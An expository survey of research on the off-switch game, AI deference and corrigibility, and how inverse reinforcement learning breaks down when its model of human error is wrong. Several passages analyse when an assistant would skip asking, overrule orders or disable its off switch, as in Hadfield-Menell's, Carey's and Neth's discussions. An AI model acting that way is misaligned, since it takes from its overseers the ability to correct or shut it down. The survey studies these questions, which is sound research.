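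| Stakes v | Act at once | Defer, constant error rate of 20% | Boltzmann error rate, β = 1 | Defer, Boltzmann human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 26.9% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 11.9% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.7% | 2.56 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.005% | 9.0 |

Raising the stakes never changes the assistant's decision when the human has a constant error rate, because it multiplies every value by the same amount. With a Boltzmann human, however, the assistant should act alone on small matters and defer on large ones.

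For a Boltzmann human, L is at most about 0.28/β, whatever the assistant believes about U. This is because, for a positive U, the loss from an error times its probability is U/(1 + exp(βU)), which peaks at about 0.28/β. Deferring is therefore best whenever min(P, M) is above that figure.

Noisy optimality sets no such limit. It requires only that every error rate be below one half, so L can be nearly (P + M)/2. On this assumption alone, deferring is certain to be the best move only if P and M are equal, which makes acting and switching off equally good. In general, noisy optimality guarantees only that deferring to the person is better than flipping a coin between the other two moves.

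### How uncertain the assistant should be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse the case where the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that

incentive to defer = σ² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrides the assistant's best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as U rises. If their answers don't depend on U, the slope is zero and only the cost of being overridden remains. The formula itself doesn't require Boltzmann choice. For a Boltzmann human the slope is β times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. (The paper uses β for the temperature, so its version divides by β.)

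In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replace the Boltzmann formula with normally distributed noise, which makes the value of deferring easy to calculate. Suppose the assistant's belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person's error in judging U also has a standard deviation of 1. Deferring is then worth 0.98, slightly less than the 1 from acting at once. If the standard deviation of the assistant's belief is 2 instead, deferring is worth 1.32.

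Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant that exaggerates its uncertainty becomes less useful. In their simulations, the assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Exaggerating loses more value when the assistant has more actions to choose between.

An assistant that ignores its uncertainty has the opposite problem. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose among the three moves. Assistants that kept a probability distribution over the person's tastes sometimes deferred, even when they only approximated it. An assistant that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

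### Costs, other sources and private information

In the basic game, asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking reduces it by c, the same calculation gives a limit of (min(P, M) − c)/(P + M), so a reduction of 0.05 halves the limit in the 90% case from 10% to 5%. In the hotel example, Rob should never ask if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.5, even if Alice is always right. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) identify feedback that reduces the payoff, repeated play and human irrationality as three changes that can each remove the incentive to defer. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree.

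Waiting can also be a disadvantage because someone else may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether assistants that would each defer when acting alone still defer when they interact with one another.

The assistant may also have a way to learn U other than from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an assistant might disable its off switch, find out U and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated assistant and a sufficiently rational person.

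A more fundamental difficulty is that the assistant may know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even a perfectly rational person may then not be worth asking. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

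| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, the two can average 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

This person is always right about modern code and always wrong about legacy code, refusing legacy code that would have worked and approving legacy code that will fail. A person who reasons perfectly can therefore fail to be noisily optimal on exactly the decisions where the assistant knows more, and neither a constant error rate nor the Boltzmann formula describes their mistakes.

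Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell them everything it has observed. If neither condition holds, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication can make the best assistant defer less. The extra information never lowers the best achievable reward, so a designer may have to choose between a higher reward and an assistant that reliably defers.

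*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistant of this kind respects shutdown requests. One is that the assistant knows what the person has observed. Another is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which fails for anyone who occasionally vetoes a good action.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that the off-switch result relies on assumptions too strong for it to guarantee that real assistants will defer. His first objection is that an assistant may not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good's standard argument that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. An agent that maximises expected utility can also have reason to refuse if it suspects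 that it may update incorrectly, and Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable.

One reply is that developers shouldn't build assistants that are especially averse to risk or ambiguity. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but says it has a drawback, since many people are averse to both and may want their assistants to be too.

His second objection is that the person's answer may be misleading. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth applies a constant error rate to the hotel example, which gives the limit of about 1.2% mentioned above. Past that limit, Rob would still be willing to listen, but he would book regardless of what she said. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring, because an assistant that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

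The 1.2% limit depends heavily on the assumption that Alice's error rate is constant. If she followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she would be wrong about 1.4% of the time on average, which is over the limit, but Rob should still ask because almost all of her mistakes would involve hotels she was nearly indifferent to. Deferring would be worth 40.48, compared with 40.50 if she never erred. Rob should stop asking only if β fell below about 0.15, where Alice would be wrong nearly 8% of the time.

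This reply works for carelessness but not for the causes Neth has in mind. A bad phone line garbles important answers as often as trivial ones, and people may have more reason to lie when more is at stake. Even under the Boltzmann formula, an assistant that is confident enough in its judgement will not ask.

Neth agrees that an assistant is right to overrule an unreliable person, provided its prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a person's preferences correctly. Neth worries that if an assistant's willingness to defer depends on its prior, designers have to specify that correctly instead, which may be just as hard. This seems to me the most important objection, since it applies to any pattern of errors. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring.

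Finally, Neth argues that even rare failures to defer matter, because a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. Neth adds that misleading answers are too common to assume that failures will be rare.

### Repeated orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the assistant can't learn from the person's answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives an order in every round. The assistant may follow the order or take a different action. They call the general model a supervision POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process with a partly hidden state, and here the hidden part is what the person values.

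Most of their analysis uses a simpler version in which one round's action doesn't affect the next. It resembles ordering lunch from a menu that changes every day. The assistant can't count requests for curry if curry is rarely available, so it has to learn what the person likes about dishes in general. Each dish has features, such as spiciness and price, and its value is a weighted sum of them:

value of dish a = θ₁ × (feature 1 of a) + θ₂ × (feature 2 of a) + …

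The person knows the weights θ, and the assistant has to infer them from the person's orders. If the weights are 3 for spiciness and −1 for price, a dish with a spiciness of 2 and a price of 1 has a value of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the person. The person follows the Boltzmann formula.

Milli and colleagues measure two things in each round:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the assistant follows the order.
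- **Autonomy advantage** is the extra reward that the assistant expects to earn compared with following the order.

A blindly obedient assistant has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. To have a positive advantage, an assistant has to disobey sometimes.

In the paper's first theorem, the optimal assistant averages the weights over everything it still considers possible and picks the best dish for that average. This works because a dish's expected value depends only on the average weights. The assistant's autonomy advantage is never negative, since the assistant could always have followed the order.

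The second theorem concerns any assistant whose estimate of the weights converges to the truth. In the long run, such an assistant follows the person's optimal orders and overrules the rest. Its obedience therefore approaches the probability that an order is optimal, and its advantage approaches the maximum possible, which is the value that the person's mistakes would have lost.

By the third theorem, the optimal assistant is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. If the person never errs, then every set of weights that fits the orders so far makes today's order the best choice, so the average of those weights does too. To prove the converse, suppose the optimal assistant always obeys. Its advantage is then always zero. By the second theorem, this advantage approaches the total loss from the person's mistakes, so that loss must be zero. The proof assumes that the assistant's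 prior doesn't rule out the true weights.

When a person errs more, the assistant can gain more by overruling them, but their orders are also weaker evidence about the weights. Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 possible actions per round and 10 features, drawing both the weights and the features from standard normal distributions. They set the temperature to 2, equivalent to β = 0.5. By a rough calculation, the person then gives the best order about half the time, and their orders earn about a third less than the best orders would.

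The simulated assistant soon earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum as its obedience fell. With noisier people, the advantage grew more slowly but eventually became larger, so an assistant may at first help these people least.

### The benefit of the doubt

The optimal assistant averages over all possible weights, which takes a lot of computation. Milli and colleagues' simulated assistant instead uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. Unlike the optimal assistant, it uses no prior distribution over what people want.

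The fourth theorem concerns the first order. An order is undominated if at least one set of weights would make it the best choice. Among three dishes with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the middle dish is dominated. It is always worth zero, and whenever the first dish is worth less than zero, the third is worth more than zero, so no weights make the middle dish the unique best choice. An assistant that chooses by its estimate of the weights can't be relied on to order a dominated dish.

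Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood assistant follows any undominated first order, because the weights that best explain a single order make that order the best choice. However, scaling up these weights always makes the order more probable, so the estimate exists only if the designer limits the size of the weights.

The optimal assistant doesn't always obey the first order, because its prior may outweigh the evidence. The maximum-likelihood assistant obeys the first order if at least one assistant that acts on an estimate of the weights would. Milli and colleagues describe this as giving people the benefit of the doubt and consider it a good property in an assistant that doesn't know the person yet.

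### Getting the error rate wrong

A designer rarely knows β, but the fifth theorem shows that a maximum-likelihood assistant takes the same actions with the wrong β as it would with the correct one. The person's choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so an assistant that assumes half the true β doubles its estimate of every weight. This doubles the estimated value of every dish without changing which is best.

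The optimal assistant can behave differently because its prior doesn't rescale in this way. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that a person prefers a mild dish to a spicy one by 1, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they prefer the spicy dish by 1. The person orders the spicy dish. This multiplies the odds that they prefer it by e^β:

- if the assistant assumes β = 1, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.68, so it overrules the order;
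- if it assumes β = 2, the odds go from 0.25 to 1.85, so it obeys.

The assistant that is optimal when its model of the person is right is therefore more sensitive to a wrong model. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robustness of maximum likelihood may help explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well in practice, since in their setting it amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1.

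### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues also gave the maximum-likelihood assistant the wrong list of features. If the list included irrelevant features, the assistant was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but its advantage still approached the maximum. If the list left out features the person cared about, the assistant was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an assistant that simply obeyed.

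As an extreme example, suppose a menu has ten dishes and the assistant thinks people care only about price. The best dish is then always the cheapest or the most expensive, depending on whether the weight on price is negative or positive. The assistant would treat an order for any of the other eight as a mistake, although the person might be avoiding an ingredient that makes them ill. An assistant that considers more features can explain more of the orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

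They also propose a way for the assistant to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had seen. By the fourth theorem, an assistant with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If it would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this assistant did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

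The test relies on disobedience to single orders, so it can detect only model errors that make orders look inexplicable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses supervision POMDPs to show that programming errors in the assistant's reward model can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer components being correct, such as one small, verified module instead of an entire prior and reward model.

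*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its assistant has five separate objectives, and it weights deference and keeping the off switch available so heavily that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. The paper proves that this assistant defers in the partially observable off-switch game, and bounds the probability of a safety violation over many steps when the assistant learns its objectives imperfectly. Deference no longer depends on the assistant's uncertainty about what the person wants. But an assistant that puts deference first also obeys mistaken vetoes, and so gives up some of the autonomy advantage.

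### Which results need the Boltzmann formula

The first and third theorems don't depend on how the likelihood of an error varies with its severity. An assistant with a correct model of the person can always choose to obey, so it never expects to do worse than a blindly obedient one. If it can also learn the weights from the orders, it can do better than the obedient one when the person sometimes errs. These arguments apply to epsilon-optimal and other noisily optimal people, as long as the assistant knows the pattern of their errors.

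The reassurance about β is narrower, because it applies only when the formula is right and the value of β is wrong. Suppose a person chooses between two dishes each day and cares only about flavour. The dishes also differ in spiciness, which varies as much as flavour and independently of it. When the tastier dish is also the spicier one, the person always orders it. When the tastier dish is milder, they order it 51% of the time and otherwise get distracted and order the spicier one. This person is noisily optimal on every menu and makes a mistake on 24.5% of days.

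The person's orders depend almost equally on flavour and spiciness, so a maximum-likelihood assistant that assumes the Boltzmann formula gives the two nearly equal weights. It picks the less tasty dish on about a quarter of days, as often as the person does, and more data doesn't help. Its mistakes are less serious than the person's, because they mostly involve dishes with similar flavours, but it never reaches the maximum advantage stated in the second theorem.

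A maximum-likelihood assistant that assumes a constant error rate would eventually get this right. If every menu has the same number of dishes, it chooses the weights that make the most past orders optimal, whatever ε it assumes, a method economists call maximum score estimation. A noisily optimal person orders the best dish on each menu more often than any other, so no weights can match more orders in the long run than the true ones. When the menu never changes and the dishes' values are unrelated, the assistant orders the dish the person has requested most often. It also follows any undominated first order, so giving the person the benefit of the doubt doesn't require the Boltzmann formula either.

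However, this assistant learns slowly. In the example, the true weights match 75.5% of the person's orders and equal weights match 75%, so the assistant would need on the order of 10,000 lunches to tell them apart. It also ignores how bad each mistake would have been, which is useful evidence if the person follows the Boltzmann formula.

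## Inferring rewards from noisy behaviour in a Markov decision process

An observer can interpret lunch orders one at a time, but someone who tidies a cluttered desk puts in a little effort now for an easier afternoon, so the observer has to consider both steps to explain the tidying. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, then looks for a reward function that would produce the observed policy under that model. The usual models are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Nobody follows any of them exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the algorithm gets the rewards wrong.

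Suppose the person's real behaviour follows a model g, so that someone with reward function R has the policy g(R). The algorithm assumes a different model f, and settles on a reward function R′ that explains the policy it sees:

f(R′) = g(R)

The algorithm is robust to the mismatch if R′ is close enough to R for every reward function the person might have. Skalse and Abate also require that R′ be close enough when the assumed model is correct, and that f be able to explain every policy that g can produce.

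### Two standards for the inferred reward

"Close enough" depends on what the assistant will do with the reward function. Skalse and Abate use two standards:

- **Same optimal policies.** R′ and R agree on which actions are best in every state.
- **Same ordering of policies.** For any two policies, good or bad, R′ and R agree on which earns more in total.

The ordering standard is stricter. In the lunch menu example, curry is worth 10, soup 9 and salad 0. Suppose an algorithm infers 10, 1 and 0. It correctly identifies ordering curry as the optimal policy, but its estimates rank a coin flip between curry and salad (5 on average) above a guaranteed soup (1), when the soup is really worth 9.

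Two reward functions can look very different and still order all policies identically. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, such as paying 2 for certain instead of 4 with a probability of one half;
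- potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps so that the discounted totals balance.

The desk example shows how shaping works. Tidying had a Q* of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If we add 1.8 to the reward for tidying and subtract 2 from the reward for whatever the person does at the clear desk, tidying still has a Q* of 0.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, although it now looks pleasant in itself. The person's choices at this desk therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions.

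### When the inferred optimal policies are right

Theorem 3.1 covers when the inferred rewards have the same optimal policies as the person's true rewards. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice achieves this, whatever the person's rewards, if and only if the person's real behaviour is noisily optimal and gives every action some positive probability.

The proof that noisy optimality is enough is short:

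1. The person is noisily optimal, so in each state the actions they take most often are those with the highest Q* under the true reward R.
2. The Boltzmann formula is also noisily optimal, so the same actions must have the highest Q* under the inferred reward R′.
3. R and R′ therefore have the same best actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies.

Conversely, suppose the person isn't noisily optimal, so that for some reward function, their most frequent actions in some state are not the best ones. The algorithm can still find a reward function that fits this behaviour, but the most frequent actions are the best under that reward function, so the algorithm gets the optimal policies wrong.

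This argument works only if the Boltzmann model can explain any policy in which every action has a positive probability. It can, because one can set Q*(s, a) to ln π(a | s) / β and then work backwards to rewards that give those values. For the person who tidies 55% of the time and starts work 45% of the time, an algorithm with β = 1 infers a gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. It correctly infers that tidying is better but underestimates the true gap, which is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5.

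The theorem holds for any noisily optimal model that can explain every such policy, but the epsilon-optimal model can't. It requires all errors to be equally frequent, so it can't explain someone who divides their choices 60%, 30% and 10% among three actions. The rewards that an algorithm based on this model would infer from such a person depend on how the algorithm handles a poor fit.

Skalse and Abate's requirement that tied actions be equally probable matters little in practice. If someone likes two layouts equally but uses one 70% of the time, a Boltzmann algorithm infers that only the more frequently used layout is optimal. It misses the other optimal policy, but an assistant that follows the one it finds still acts optimally.

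Theorem 3.1 is the multi-step counterpart of the most-frequent-arm rule. In the environment where the algorithm observed the person, an assistant could get the same answer by counting the person's choices in each state and copying the most common one, without inferring any rewards. A reward function is useful for tasks that counting can't do, such as comparing mistakes or planning in a new situation, but Theorem 3.1 gives no guarantee for these tasks.

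### When the whole ordering is right

Theorem 3.2 shows that an algorithm assuming Boltzmann choice recovers the right ordering of policies exactly when the person is Boltzmann-rational, though possibly with a different β from the one the algorithm assumes.

Rescaling, shaping and moving reward between outcomes are the only changes to the rewards that preserve the ordering. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. The other two changes don't affect a Boltzmann-rational person's choices, so an error in β is the only error in the model that leaves the ordering unchanged.

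The person's β may differ from one reward function to another, since they might be more careful in a job they care about, but it has to be the same in every state. If someone chooses with β = 1 at a cluttered desk and β = 10 at a clear one, an algorithm that assumes a single β will infer gaps in value between actions that are ten times too large at the clear desk relative to those at the cluttered one. It will still identify the best action in both states, but it may misjudge which mistakes are worse.

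Theorem 3.3 explains why algorithms that assume perfect optimality tolerate no departures from that assumption. The only input to such an algorithm is the set of actions the person takes in each state. With two states and two actions, there are three possibilities in each state (one action, the other, or both), so there are nine possible observations. There are also exactly nine sets of reward functions that share the same optimal policies, and each observation corresponds to a different set. So if the person behaves differently from the model under any reward function, the algorithm assigns that reward function to the wrong set.

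An algorithm of this kind can't recover the ordering even when its assumption is right, because someone who always orders curry doesn't reveal whether the soup is nearly as good. The only exception is the trivial case of one state and two actions.

| Assumed model | Real behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only the assumed model | None, with the trivial exception |
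| Boltzmann | Any noisily optimal policy with all actions possible | Boltzmann with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with any entropy weight |

The last row is Theorem 3.4. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the analysis and argue that many other models should also tolerate errors in their own noise level and little else. They prove that if a model's policies change smoothly with the rewards, they must depend on the scale of the rewards, unless the model gives the same policy for every reward function. This is because any reward function can be shrunk towards zero, where all reward functions are nearly the same. The epsilon-optimal human's policy doesn't depend on scale, so it has to change abruptly. As the gap between two options passes through zero, the human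 switches from choosing one 95% of the time to choosing the other 95% of the time.

### The flattened stakes of an epsilon-optimal human

Because an epsilon-optimal human ignores scale, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice can't recover how much each decision matters to them. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the human takes the better action 95% of the time. The algorithm turns the log-odds into a value gap of

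ln(0.95/0.05) / β = ln 19 / β ≈ 2.94/β

whether the real gap is 1 or 1,000.

Suppose a person makes two decisions every day, where to put the monitor (a reward gap of 1 between the better and worse options) and which of two pills to take (a gap of 1,000). They choose the worse option 5% of the time in each. An assistant has time to check only one decision. Checking the pills would save an average of 50 a day, and checking the monitor would save 0.05. But an assistant that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 infers from the 5% error rate that both gaps are about 2.94. It therefore estimates the saving at 0.05 × 2.94 ≈ 0.15 for both and has no reason to prefer checking the pills.

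A small difference in carefulness makes the assistant choose wrongly. If the person slips on 10% of monitor decisions, the assistant estimates that gap as ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the saving from checking as 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the pills, so it checks the monitor. The person is noisily optimal in both decisions, and the assistant knows the best action in both, as Theorem 3.1 guarantees. But to decide where to help, it also has to rank two suboptimal policies correctly, one that errs on the pills and one that errs on the monitor.

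More data from the same two decisions won't help, and neither will a better estimate of β. The assistant would need other evidence about the stakes, which it could get by, for example, asking the person or watching them choose between the two kinds of loss.

### Why the maximum causal entropy model falls outside the class

In the maximum causal entropy model, the person's bonus for random choices is, at each step, a weight α times the entropy of the policy in that state, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The resulting policy has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" version of Q* that includes future bonuses:

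soft Q(s, a) = expected value of [reward now + γα ln Σ_b exp(soft Q(s′, b)/α)]

where s′ is the next state and the sum is over the actions b available there. In a single decision with nothing to follow, the two models coincide.

To see how they differ over two steps, suppose a person can take an action worth 1 that ends the task, or move to a second state with ten options worth 0.9 each. There is no discounting. The first action is better by 0.1. With α = 0.1, however, the soft value of moving on is

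0.1 × ln(10 × e^(0.9/0.1)) = 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 1.13

which is more than 1. The person moves on with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.3) ≈ 79%, and so takes the worse action most of the time. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, the same level of noise, compares 1 with 0.9 and takes the better action 73% of the time.

This may be reasonable. In their extended paper, Skalse and Abate defend the model as describing someone who avoids plans that are sensitive to mistakes. Their example is a traveller who takes a slow direct train because the faster route fails if they miss a connection. Similarly, someone who expects to choose carelessly later might like a state where every option is worth 0.9.

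Still, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice will infer from this person's behaviour that moving on is the better action. The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose the ten options are worth 1.1 each, so that moving on is now better, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 does so 73% of the time. An algorithm that assumes maximum causal entropy with α = 0.1 attributes part of this preference to the bonus, which is worth 0.23. It therefore infers that the options are worth only about 0.87 each and recommends the other action. It makes this mistake even with unlimited data and the right noise level.

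### Limited data and restricted rewards

All these theorems assume that the algorithm has the person's exact policy, as it would after infinite observation. With limited data, it may not identify even the most frequent action in each state. Suppose a person chooses the better of two actions 55% of the time, and an algorithm records 100 choices in each of 20 states. In about 13% of states, or two or three of the 20, the person will have chosen the worse action more often. If the algorithm can assign any reward to any action, it will fit these chance results exactly and recommend the worse action in those states.

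Practical algorithms reduce the problem by restricting the possible rewards, for example to weighted sums of a few features, so that evidence from one state applies to others. Skalse and Abate show that their results also apply to restricted sets of reward functions. The assumed model must still be able to explain every policy the person might have, but with only the allowed reward functions.

That condition is easy to violate. The diner in the previous section who was sometimes distracted by spiciness was noisily optimal, yet an algorithm that assumed Boltzmann choice often picked the wrong dish. Theorem 3.1 didn't apply because the algorithm restricted values to weighted sums of flavour and spiciness, and no weights fitted the diner's orders exactly. If it could have given each dish on each menu any reward, it would have fitted the orders and been right every time, but it would have learned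 nothing about new menus.

### New environments and wrong discount factors

An assistant usually infers a reward function so that it can act in new situations. Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, an algorithm using any of the three standard models can't guarantee that the inferred reward function gives the right optimal policies, even if its model of the person is perfect. Changing the starting state is harmless, because the inferred reward function already gives the optimal actions in every state.

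At the desk, an algorithm given the person's exact β can infer that tidying is better by 1.5, but not where that value comes from. It might infer an immediate reward of 1.5 for tidying and no value for a clear desk. Suppose the person then moves to a shared office, where a colleague's papers cover the desk again as soon as it is tidied, ending the session. Tidying now takes effort and brings no benefit, so the person would be better off starting work, but an assistant using the inferred reward would still tidy.

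An error in the assumed discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 1, or stop at a shop, which gives no reward now but makes getting home worth 2. They use a discount factor of 0.9, so stopping is worth 1.8. An algorithm assumes 0.89 and infers that the stop gives a reward of 891.8 and the trip home from the shop −1,000. This fits the person's behaviour perfectly, because 891.8 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1.8. But with the correct discount factor, the inferred rewards make stopping worth 891.8 − 900 = −8.2, so an assistant that uses them with that factor would go straight home.

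If the assistant planned with the same wrong factor of 0.89, it would stop at the shop, as the person prefers. The two errors cancel as long as the assistant stays in the same environment, because the inferred reward then only reproduces the person's most frequent choices. Using the reward function with a different discount factor or in a different environment is risky. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much the discount factor matters, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely tell which value a person used.

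### How a small error can have a large effect

A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This seems hard to reconcile with Theorem 3.1, which allows any pattern of mistakes by the person as long as the best action remains the most frequent.

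Part of the explanation is that they now measure how far apart two reward functions are, instead of only checking whether the two are equivalent. Their measure first removes differences due to shaping, scale and the movement of reward between outcomes. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions order all policies identically, 1 if they order them in exactly opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function can't do much harm as judged by the other. The measure therefore builds on the standard that two reward functions should order policies the same way, while Theorem 3.1 guarantees only the right optimal policies.

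Using this measure, they prove that no model whose policies vary continuously with the rewards is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 prefers the left-hand layout by 0.01, and so chooses it 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the algorithm infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the largest possible.

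The bias here changes the person's behaviour by only half a percentage point, but they are no longer noisily optimal, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover them and the two results are consistent. When someone is nearly indifferent between actions, a small change in their behaviour can be enough to end noisy optimality. If the person chooses the best action in every state with a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than any other, a change of less than 5 points in each probability can't alter the inferred optimal policies. A minimum margin also gave the assistant a uniform guarantee in the bandit.

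In the example, the wrong inference reduces the person's reward by only 0.01 each time. Ruling out tiny rewards would not solve the problem, because Skalse and Abate show that it persists even if every reward function considered has the same overall size. In the trip home, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 900 for stopping at the shop and −1,000 for continuing home cancel exactly. Adding a preference of 0.01 for or against the stop gives two reward functions that contain large numbers and produce almost identical behaviour, but differ on whether stopping is best.

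They also prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, removes every guarantee stronger than a distance of 0.5, which is what one would expect from an unrelated reward function. For transition probabilities, their example is a grid on which the person's moves are slippery. A step to the right lands them to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Consider two reward functions:

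- one pays 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward one;
- the other pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left.

Both reward functions give a reward of 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" is worth 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Each of the other directions also has the same average reward under both functions, so no behaviour on that grid can distinguish them. On a grid without slipping, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

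These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee, even if the algorithm would do well for nearly all others. An algorithm biased towards simple or small rewards would be unlikely to infer that a trip home is worth −1,000. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward probably belongs to some restricted set, and the algorithm searches within that set, then robustness there makes a good inference probable. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the designer then has to know that the true reward belongs to the set.

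Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same question in 2022, using the ordinary distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for reward functions with opposite orderings, and that many of the earlier results require strong log-concavity, a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the worst case. Skalse and Abate's extended paper cites an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examine the rewards it produces, and they suggest combining it with other sources of information.

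### The harm from overestimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that assuming too high a β, and so overestimating how accurately people choose, can make the inferred rewards much less accurate and give the policies based on them much higher regret. They tested this in simulations and then with real people, using several kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. In the theory discussed so far, by contrast, an error in β is the only mistake treated as harmless. It doesn't affect the ordering, and Milli and colleagues found that it doesn't affect a maximum-likelihood assistant's actions when people give orders.

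The theory assumes that the algorithm can freely rescale its answer, but an algorithm that considers only a limited set of reward functions cannot. Suppose a person with β = 1 prefers the left-hand layout by 2, and so chooses it 88% of the time. Suppose also that the algorithm considers only two possibilities, that the left is better by 2 or that the right is better by 0.2.

If β is assumed to be 10, someone with the strong preference for the left would almost never choose the right. Each choice of the left multiplies the odds in favour of that preference by about 8, but each choice of the right divides them by about 430 million, which cancels more than nine choices of the left. The person chooses the left only about seven times for every choice of the right, so the algorithm assigns an increasingly high probability to the right being better. Near-indifference fits the choices better because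 it makes none of them a serious mistake.

If the algorithm instead assumes β = 0.1, each choice of the left multiplies the odds by 1.11 and each choice of the right divides them by 1.12. The algorithm learns slowly but reaches the right answer. Both assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten, but in this example only the overestimate leads to the wrong conclusion. Because the person is noisily optimal, counting their choices would have been enough to identify the better action. Even with β = 10, the algorithm would have fitted the choices perfectly if it could have considered a preference of 0.2 for the left.

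Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from data for each type of feedback instead of using a default value. They found that this improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. The best value of β also affects which questions an assistant should ask. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations, even with the same β for both, although Ghosal and colleagues had expected demonstrations to be the most informative kind of feedback.

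Newer methods still often take β as given. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses where a person should start their next demonstration to learn the most about their rewards. In one test, a simulated expert crosses a 6 × 6 grid containing water, mud and lava. The algorithm is given the rewards for the goal (100) and an ordinary square (−1), and has to infer the reward for each of the three hazards, which lies between −100 and 0.

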